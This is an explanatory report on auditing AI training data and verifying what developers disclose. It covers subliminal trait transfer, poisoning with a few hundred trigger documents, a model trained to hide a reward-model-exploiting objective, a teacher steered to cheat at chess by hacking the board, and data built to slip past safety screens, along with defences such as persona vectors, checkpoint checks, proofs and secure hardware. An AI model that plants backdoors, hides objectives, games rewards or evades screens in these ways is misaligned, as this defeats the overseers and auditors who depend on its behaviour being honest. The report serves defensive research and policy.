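The theorem covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps, taken from new weights, will keep moving the student the same way. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the guarantee weakens when the teacher has moved far from the shared start. An auditor also can't use the theorem to predict whether the movement will be large enough to change the student's behavior, or which traits will appear. In the experiments in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), preferences for related things also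 rose, often by more than the teacher's own.

### How far subliminal learning extends

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. Most of the experiments on open-weight models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on to them. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, which has 16 million weights, an add-on of rank 8 has 64,000. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and weaker at both higher and lower ranks. When they trained all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. It also largely disappeared if the student's standing instructions during the test differed from those during training. With no instructions during the test, the rate for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

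If a model doesn't pick up a trait in one training setup, that doesn't show that the data are harmless. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that some models did not pick up a trait in the usual setup but did when the researchers trained a different part of the network.

The effect also extends to skills. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated requests. They removed anything related to counting letters or spelling, which left 11,000 answers. Training a student on these raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In a control run, a student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests did not improve. The best single steering vector reached only 48.8%, so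 Blank and colleagues' explanation may not cover skills like this one.

Dubiński and colleagues also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers not steered to cheat. In another test, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name.

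The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain more information than the numbers alone. A developer that trains this way but publishes only the text leaves out part of what the student learned from.

Different starting weights don't always prevent the transfer. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of requests. They also found that a selected subset of a real preference dataset, in which people or models compared pairs of answers, could carry a hidden tendency to several models.

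These results matter for disclosure because developers rely heavily on text written by other models. To judge the risk, an auditor would need to know three things that the text itself doesn't show: which model wrote each synthetic dataset, what instructions that model had, and whether it shared starting weights with the model under audit.

### A few hundred documents among millions

An auditor might also miss harmful documents because there are so few of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and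 normal text otherwise, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. If the other documents averaged 1,400 tokens, the average in the Olmo 2 data, the corpus had about 186 million documents, and one in 740,000 was poisoned. An auditor who read a random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1.3% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 2.2 million.

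In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's pre-training mix, 250 documents would be about one in 17 million, and the auditor would need a sample of 50 million. Souly and colleagues did not test a corpus that large, so an attacker might need more documents there. A program could search the whole corpus for gibberish, but only if someone thought to look for it. An attacker with a different aim could also use documents that look ordinary.

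Souly and colleagues got similar results with other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and another, added during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Datasets that pass inspection separately

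Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data can create a hidden backdoor, even when the poisoned data have little effect on their own. In a harmless version of the experiment that used old bird names, the added data raised the share of nineteenth-century answers to prompts containing the trigger from 8.1% to 71.9%. An auditor who tested only the poisoned dataset could reasonably conclude that it was safe. To find the backdoor, she would have to test the mixture that the developer used.

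In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data written to pass a safety screen can still make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found a similar effect with screened advice, but their screen was a fixed filter. The Anthropic result suggests that a screen can also fail when someone is trying to get past it.

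### Finding by experiment what reading misses

These results count against the idea that reading the data lets someone anticipate what the model will learn, though they don't affect simpler claims about a corpus, such as whether it contains a certain novel. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how well AI models can predict the effects of training from the data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 faults, such as flattery and deception. Leading AI models then read 100 examples from a dataset and predicted whether training on it would make a given fault more common. Their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Fable 5 was right 51% of the time on a test where half the answers were yes.

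Chen and colleagues did better by having a model search the whole dataset for signs of corruption, then using a simple formula to combine its findings with how often each fault had emerged in earlier training runs. This method reached an AUC of 0.80 and was right about 70% of the time on the balanced test. It may do worse on real training runs, because the datasets were tiny compared with a pre-training corpus and the faults were measured with multiple-choice questions.

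Someone who has the right model can identify the trait even from subliminal data. Hu and colleagues searched for the instructions that would make the original model most likely to produce the teacher's numbers. The instructions they recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they instead had a language model propose instructions from examples, it never named the animal, even though it was given the scores of its earlier proposals.

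Egan and colleagues can look for a hidden trait without knowing what kind of trait it is. They fine-tune the same starting model on several datasets from one teacher and look for the weight change that is most consistent across them. In their tests, this change matched the teacher's favorite animal. But the method always finds some consistent change, even if there is no hidden trait, so an auditor has to amplify the change and see how it affects the model's behavior.

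Both methods require the data and the starting weights. Most of the discoveries also required them, because the researchers had to change the training data while keeping everything else the same. For example, they compared insecure code with secure code, and numbers from a cat-loving teacher with numbers from a neutral one. An outsider with only a finished model can't make such comparisons. With fully open models, they take much less computation. Souly and colleagues tested many variants of the language-switching backdoor on Pythia, whose developers had published its code, its checkpoints and the internal state of its training procedure. They could train for a few hundred steps from the halfway point instead of training a new model for each variant.

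## Studying data and representations together

An auditor usually has to trace odd behavior back to its cause without knowing what anyone planted in the training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic staged such a search by training a model to pursue a secret aim, which four teams then tried to identify.

### One model and four teams

The aim concerned reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer and then use to score answers in reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how Marks and colleagues made it from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on a corpus that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking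 advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviors, not just individual examples.

*When AI Snitches*, a secondhand account by the software company Maxim AI, reports that three teams had the model's weights and training data, while a fourth could only query the model. The first three used behavioral tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the data. All three succeeded by finding the invented documents, and the fourth team failed.

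So auditors with both kinds of access can uncover a concealed objective. But we can't tell from the game which kind mattered, because each team had either both the data and the weights or neither. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

The game also used only one model, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a harmless one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models in a later test. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, none of the three had been trained in concealment.

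### Taking tools away from an AI auditor

AI agents can replay such a game from scratch, whereas people can play it only once because they then know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs, or 42% when another program pooled the findings of many runs. Data search and interpretability tools were both key to winning. Anthropic published one agent's report, which mentions more than 630 references to fictional studies in the training data.

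The two kinds of tool were not really separate, though. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder was partly a complicated way of searching the data. They therefore trained a new autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on generic text only. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools:

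| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some runs found the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Pre-training data, including the invented documents | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More runs found the root cause | No reliable gain |

Agents did better with the pre-training data alone than with everything. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from post-training, so when they had post-training data they mostly searched there. Without it, they soon searched for "reward model" and found the documents. Combining data and internals was therefore most useful when the agent had plenty of data but was searching the wrong part of it. An agent could get the model to put chocolate in a recipe, apply the NLA to the answer, and read a description that mentioned known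 reward model biases.

The NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under audit, which had already learned from the documents. The choice of layer also mattered, as explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The NLA helped agents explain the odd behaviors but did not significantly increase the number they found.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data. They examined it with an existing autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model gave a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals or recommended a movie. It was also active on the documents describing these biases, which links the behaviors to a likely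 source. But in the original Llama the feature responds to chemistry and machine learning, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

### Scoring examples before training

A developer can also use a model's representations to screen data before training on it. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors for this and other purposes. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find one. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and another model discards answers that fail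 to do so or make no sense. The vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that show its opposite.

*Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy, hallucinations* explains how Chen's team scored eight fine-tuning datasets. For each prompt, they compared the activations on the dataset's answer with those on the answer the model would have given anyway. The resulting score, called the projection difference, can be written as

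$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big]\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where *xᵢ* is a prompt, *yᵢ* the dataset's answer, *y′ᵢ* the model's own answer, *a* the average activation over an answer at one layer, and *v* the persona vector. Suppose *v* scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), the dataset's answer gives (3, 4) and the model's own answer gives (2, 1). The projections are 5 and 2, so this example scores 3. If the model's own answer had also projected to 5, the example would score zero, however sycophantic it was, because it would push the model no further in that direction.

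VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's personality* describes the score as highly predictive of how training changes the model. The score depends on both the model and the text, while a text filter can only use the text. If a dataset scores badly but is too useful to discard, the developer can add the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then pushes the model less toward the trait, because the added vector already supplies it. In Chen's experiments, this limited the trait without lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, whereas subtracting the vector after training did lower them.

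An auditor has to choose the traits in advance, and the score covers only those. Finding a vector can also be difficult if the model refuses to show the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard procedure fails, researchers can sometimes use a vector from a related fine-tuned model instead, so a failed extraction is not evidence that the model lacks a direction for the trait.

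### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the fine-tuning data are secret but the model is available from before and after, an auditor can try to infer the subject of the data from what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and computed

$$\delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

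at each of the first five tokens, where *h* is the activation vector at the middle layer. They averaged δ over the texts, translated it into the tokens it most resembled, and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had learned to love cats through subliminal learning. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no information about the activations. Both agents did worse on details, where the first scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

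Minder and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own result. In most of these datasets, all the examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject even when the input is unrelated. When the researchers undid the change along δ, the models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests overfitting.

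The trace largely disappeared when the training data were more varied. After the researchers mixed 40,000 fine-tuning documents with the same number of web texts, no agent averaged above two out of five, the grade for naming the general subject. Mixing sometimes also made the models learn the intended false facts less well. The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues cite these findings as one reason for training their models in several ways.

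An auditor could still use the comparison to check a disclosure. If δ points to stock trading and the published fine-tuning data contain nothing about finance, the developer should have to explain why. The developer could still have left out a dataset when δ points to no particular topic, especially if that dataset was mixed with other material.

### Following a concept through training

With a fully open model, researchers can look for when in training a representation first appears. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 for four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor. Usable vectors first appeared within 0.22% of pre-training, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Steering with the evil vector reached its full effect early, while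 the humor vector had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is far from identical but much closer than unrelated directions would be. The early vectors also steered the finished assistant, though sometimes only modestly. In one test, steering raised the average score for evil from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100. Training on pairs of better and worse answers weakened the steering effect for evil and sycophancy more than other stages did, but it didn't erase the directions. A similar study of an 8-billion-weight Apertus model had broadly similar results, though its first available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through training.

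These experiments show when the directions formed but not which documents formed them. Thirteen billion tokens is still too much to read, and the text that came before a direction did not necessarily cause it. But because the directions form so early, testing possible causes should take fairly little compute. For example, someone could repeat only the first 0.22% of pre-training without stories about villains. Moskvoretskii and colleagues propose searching for the responsible data as a next step.

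Comparing checkpoints can also separate the effects of different training stages. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study of the replicated Llama model, found features that were more active when the model hid its objective than when it admitted it. Training had created some of these features and strengthened others that already existed. *When are concealment features learned* compares four of them across three checkpoints, which could help show whether a feature came from the invented documents or from later training in concealment.

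Researchers can also read features from the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied autoencoders to training runs on the strategy game Diplomacy. The features revealed role-playing, garbled output and switches between languages. A language model's summaries of the same games revealed different things, including bugs in the game environment.

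Attributing a feature to particular documents is harder. Vetter and colleagues found which web documents activate persona features most strongly, but these are only possible sources of the features, because a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, tried to recover training points from the weights of tiny networks. Each hidden unit computes exp(−(*wx* + *b*)²), which is highest at *x* = −*b*/*w*, so a unit with *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6 responds most strongly to 0.3. They treated that peak as a guess at a training input, and the network's output there as a guess at its label. An extra training term that pulled the peaks toward the data reduced the average error by 1% to 13%, but the method still did not usefully recover the data when there were five or more training points. The error in those cases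 was at least 0.57, while guessing the middle of the range for every point would give about 0.5.

### Larger models without planted behavior

Anthropic used an NLA to trace an accidental fault in Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model that sometimes switched languages, to half-translated training examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian case, the prompt contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". Retraining without the faulty examples would directly test whether they caused the problem.

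Tools that work on planted behavior may be less useful for ordinary questions about a model. Anthropic asked agents to read a conversation and predict whether a given change to it would alter the model's behavior. Some agents could also take five readings of the model's activations, using one of three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games. Agents with any of these tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation.

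## Verifying a disclosure without publishing the data

An auditor who searches a corpus or compares it with a model's internals usually has to trust that the developer handed over the right corpus. A developer that shows an auditor its training data is claiming both that it used these data and that it used no others. Shen and colleagues call these two properties precision and recall.

The auditor can check whether the developer used the disclosed documents in training by sampling them. If the developer never used 5% of them, a random sample of 100 will include at least one unused document more than 99% of the time. She can then look for signs that the model was trained on the sampled documents, for instance with membership inference, which is weak for one document but stronger when pooled over many.

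An auditor can't sample documents she hasn't been shown. Any text could be missing from the list, and even a tiny omission could matter, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To confirm that the developer left nothing out, she has to check the training computation and establish that the disclosed data alone produce the released weights.

### Committing to a dataset

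A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its corpus before training and keep the corpus secret. An auditor who later inspects the corpus recomputes the hash, and a mismatch shows that the corpus has changed.

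Hashing the documents in a tree lets the developer prove that one is in the corpus without revealing the rest. The developer hashes each document, hashes the results in pairs, repeats until a single hash remains, and publishes that hash. To prove that a corpus of 5 billion documents contains a certain novel, it shows the novel and the 33 other hashes needed to recompute the published one, which take up about a kilobyte. If the developer sorted the document hashes before building the tree, it can also prove that an exact text is absent by revealing the two adjacent hashes between which that text's hash would fall. But a copy of the novel with one comma changed has a different hash, so proving that one exact text is absent does little to show that the novel is absent.

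A commitment prevents the developer from later changing its claim about which data it used, but does not show that the developer trained the model on those data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims about a model's datasets, code and settings, tied to a hash of the released file. Customers can confirm that the claims belong to the file they downloaded, but must still take the developer's word that the claims are true.

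### Checking the data against checkpoints

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a protocol for testing the developer's word. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints it saved along the way. The protocol then has four parts:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
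2. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data that supposedly came just before it.
3. She measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for outliers.
4. She retrains suspicious segments and compares her weights with the developer's.

Without the seed, a developer could choose starting weights close to the final ones, or arrange invented data to steer the weights to the values it wanted. The seed makes the order of the data depend on the whole corpus, so changing one character reshuffles all of it. The developer would need a false corpus whose order happens to fit the checkpoints, and the only known way to find one is trial and error.

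The test for recent training uses the effect that Chang and colleagues saw with their Mars passages, where a model predicts a text best just after training on it. Choi and colleagues define a document's score as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out texts} - \text{loss on } d$$

for a checkpoint with weights *W*. If held-out texts have an average loss of 3.2 and document *d* has a loss of 3.1, the score is 0.1. Averaged over a segment of the data, the score peaks at the next checkpoint. Scoring 1% of the documents adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting any retraining.

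They tried out several false disclosures on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights:

| False disclosure | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one training run to the end of another, to hide the second run's earlier data | Caught: the weights jump, and the model shows no memory of the data before the join |
| Filling that jump with invented checkpoints | Caught: the invented checkpoints do not fit the data before them |
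| Skipping 5% or more of the claimed data in a segment | Caught: too many documents have low scores |
| Secretly adding 50% more data from the same source to a segment, or 5% from another source | Missed by the scores, but caught by the weight movement and by retraining |
| Secretly adding a modest amount of data to a few segments | Missed |

Small additions matter because they include planted backdoors and individual copyrighted books. If only one of 1,000 training segments contains undisclosed data, an auditor who retrains ten segments chosen at random has a 1% chance of picking it. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model makes its attempts during training and the developer can't hash them in advance.

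*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moved the checking into the training run. A program on the developer's machines hashes the data for every step, takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and adds both to a chain of signed records. It also replays a random 1% of the steps to confirm that the recorded data produce the recorded change. This slowed training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights. A verifier with the weights and the data can check whether the developer used a particular text or left it out. If the verifier has only the weights, the method guards only against undeclared additions.

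If the developer falsifies *k* steps and the program replays each step with probability *p*, the chance that it replays none of the false ones is (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is 0.7% for 500 false steps, 37% for 100 and 99% for a single one. In their tests, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over training, which makes it easier to catch than data packed into a few steps. The method also assumes that the developer can't forge or take apart the disguised program that signs the records, even though it runs on the developer's machines.

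### When an honest rerun does not match

An outside auditor who retrains a segment may have different chips from the developer's, and different chips round differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that comes out as 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a segment if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W - W \rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W - W_0 \rVert + \lVert W - W_0 \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

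where *W*₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, *W* the developer's weights at the end, *Ŵ* the auditor's, and ε the tolerance. If both runs moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.5 apart, the ratio is 0.05. A developer can hide any change smaller than the tolerance, and small changes to the weights may be enough for a backdoor.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the tolerance by fixing the order in which numbers are added. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, using RepOps, a library from *Verde* (2025) that gives identical results on different makes of chip. They also made the order of the data independent of the number of chips. Anyone can replay one of the 80,957 training steps on a single ordinary computer and compare the hash of the result with the published one.

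If volunteers together replay every step, the developer cannot hide undisclosed data, because one extra document would change the hash. This is the most complete check so far on whether anything was left out, but training took about five times as long as with standard software, and checking every step means repeating the whole run. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that reran all training would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had earlier proposed rerunning only selected segments for this reason. Open-1B also keeps nothing confidential, since volunteers need the data. A company could let a single auditor replay the training in secret, but that auditor would need a lot of computing power.

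*Hawkeye* instead imitates a graphics chip's rounding on an ordinary processor. This would let the developer train at full speed and leave the extra work to the auditor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince a verifier that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the developer first commits to both, then rewrites the training step as equations in whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them.

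Many of these equations are long sums, since every entry in a matrix product is a sum. Suppose the developer claims that four secret numbers add up to 10. The numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are the values of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The proof goes as follows:

1. The developer adds up the values over *y* and sends the verifier *g*(*x*) = 3 + 4*x*. She checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
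2. She picks a random *x*, say 5, for which *g* is 23. The developer now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 23, so it sends *h*(*y*) = 11 + *y*. She checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. She picks a random *y*, say 8, for which *h* is 19. The developer opens its commitment at that one point, which gives *f*(5, 8) = 1 + 10 + 8 = 19.

A developer that falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a wrong line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the wrong line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the randomly chosen *x*. The developer would then have to defend that value as the next sum, and would almost certainly be left with a false claim each round until the opened commitment exposed it. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 such rounds. Real proofs draw the random numbers from a very large range and add steps to hide the values this example reveals.

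Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with earlier ones, including Kaizen, which proves full training steps for an image classifier. The largest models with proofs of training are language models whose training changes only a small LoRA add-on. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such system.

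| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A full training step | 10 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLoRA | A training step for a small add-on | 13 billion weights | Up to 249 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step with zkLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving the larger Olmo 3 model's 47 days of training before post-training would take about 129 years on the same machines. Proving updates to all the weights would probably take even longer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system for add-ons, which takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and combines the steps into one proof that a laptop can check in 0.2 seconds. But a proof about an add-on doesn't cover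 the base model's training data, which is usually what people want to know about.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks some texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts. An auditor could use this to run a membership test on a secret model and trust the reported losses, although the test would still be as weak as any other membership test. The 131-second figure is the sum of separately timed operations, not the time for one complete proof.

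Even a full proof of training would show only that the weights came from data with a certain hash. For outsiders to know what the data contained, someone would still have to inspect them, or the developer would have to prove further facts about them.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, which the machine's operator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the software it loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so someone elsewhere can check what is running. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection in systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips covers the graphics chips and the links between them as well as the main processor.

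*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how hardware could help verify a disclosure about training data. The hardware signs a record of the software it starts with, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor compares the signatures with the developer's logs. If the attested software refuses unsigned data, the developer can't secretly add a dataset during the run. The auditor also has to match the released weights to the run's output, because the developer could have trained them further on another machine.

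The overhead is far smaller than for zero-knowledge proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for running a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and near zero for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for answering prompts, and the overhead may be higher for training. For older graphics chips without this protection, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a secure processor that sends them the heavy computation and recomputes a random share of the results to check them.

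The main weakness is that the developer under audit often keeps the machines in its own building. *Technical Options* noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering. Outsiders also have to trust the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own plan to run safety tests inside secure hardware without exposing the model or the test data. Nvidia trains models too, so an attestation of its Nemotron models on its own chips would require outsiders to trust the company under audit.

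### Letting an auditor in

A developer can also show the data to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors suing it over copyright examine its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their protocol, in which the developer would at first hand over only hashes, and would supply the full data and weights only on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

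Auditors can work with weights and activations remotely by sending a probe or a fine-tuning job to the developer's servers, which run it and return only the results. A probe returns one score per text, so this exposes much less than sharing the raw activations would. The auditor has to trust that the servers ran her code on the right model, which attestation could help confirm.

Logs let an auditor reconstruct decisions made before she arrived. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a dated record that reveals later tampering. For pre-training, it would list each data source with its license, the filters, the dataset versions, and who approved the run or waived a rule for a particular source. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version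 was running and who authorized it, but this information is often scattered across emails and configuration files. Such a log exposes changes to old entries, but it does not expose entries that were false when written or datasets that nobody logged.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, study its representations, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Training data and internal documents help the auditor choose tests and trace faults to their source. The paper also argued that auditors should state what access they had, since finding no problems by chatting with a model is weaker evidence than finding none by examining its weights.

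Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, extend the argument to claims that a model has no hidden objective or won't deceive its overseers. A model that conceals an objective during tests produces the same record as a model without one, so no number of clean tests can establish that a model has no hidden objective. They accept that such tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias. They also compared the access implicitly assumed in 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents with the access outside evaluators routinely get. In each of the seven documents they examined in most detail, the two didn't match for at least one claim.

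Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add probes, interventions on activations, and comparisons from before and after training to the access they already voluntarily give evaluators. As evidence, they cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, and Anthropic's hidden-objective game, though the game did not separate the value of internals from that of the training data. White-box access doesn't remove the basic problem, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to close the gap by itself.

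Developers worry that their models could be stolen. A model with 535 billion weights takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight, so a copy would fit on a portable drive, and a thief could run it without paying for its training. Access to the corpus could also reveal trade secrets and personal data. Casper and colleagues answer that developers can limit these risks with controlled remote access, secure rooms and legal duties like those of financial auditors. Cost is harder to avoid, because audits take staff time and computing power, and retraining even a few segments of a large run requires hardware like the developer's. Seth and Sankarapu add that pressure to release quickly and national competition favor tests that need only the model's outputs.

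New voluntary commitments in the United States will increase the number of audits, but they may not give auditors access to training data and model internals, which leading developers have seldom shared so far. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Neither deadline covers access to training data or activations. An auditor can use documents and interviews to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but to check what a model was trained on, she would also need the data, the checkpoints and permission to rerun part of the training.

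## Laws and proposals for disclosing training data

The European Union and California now require developers to publish a description of their training data, but not to give outsiders access to the data itself. Several proposals would let authors find out whether a developer used a particular work.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. A provider is any company or other body that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The summary must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers data from every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training, whether or not copyright protects the data. It need not cover documents that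 a model looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

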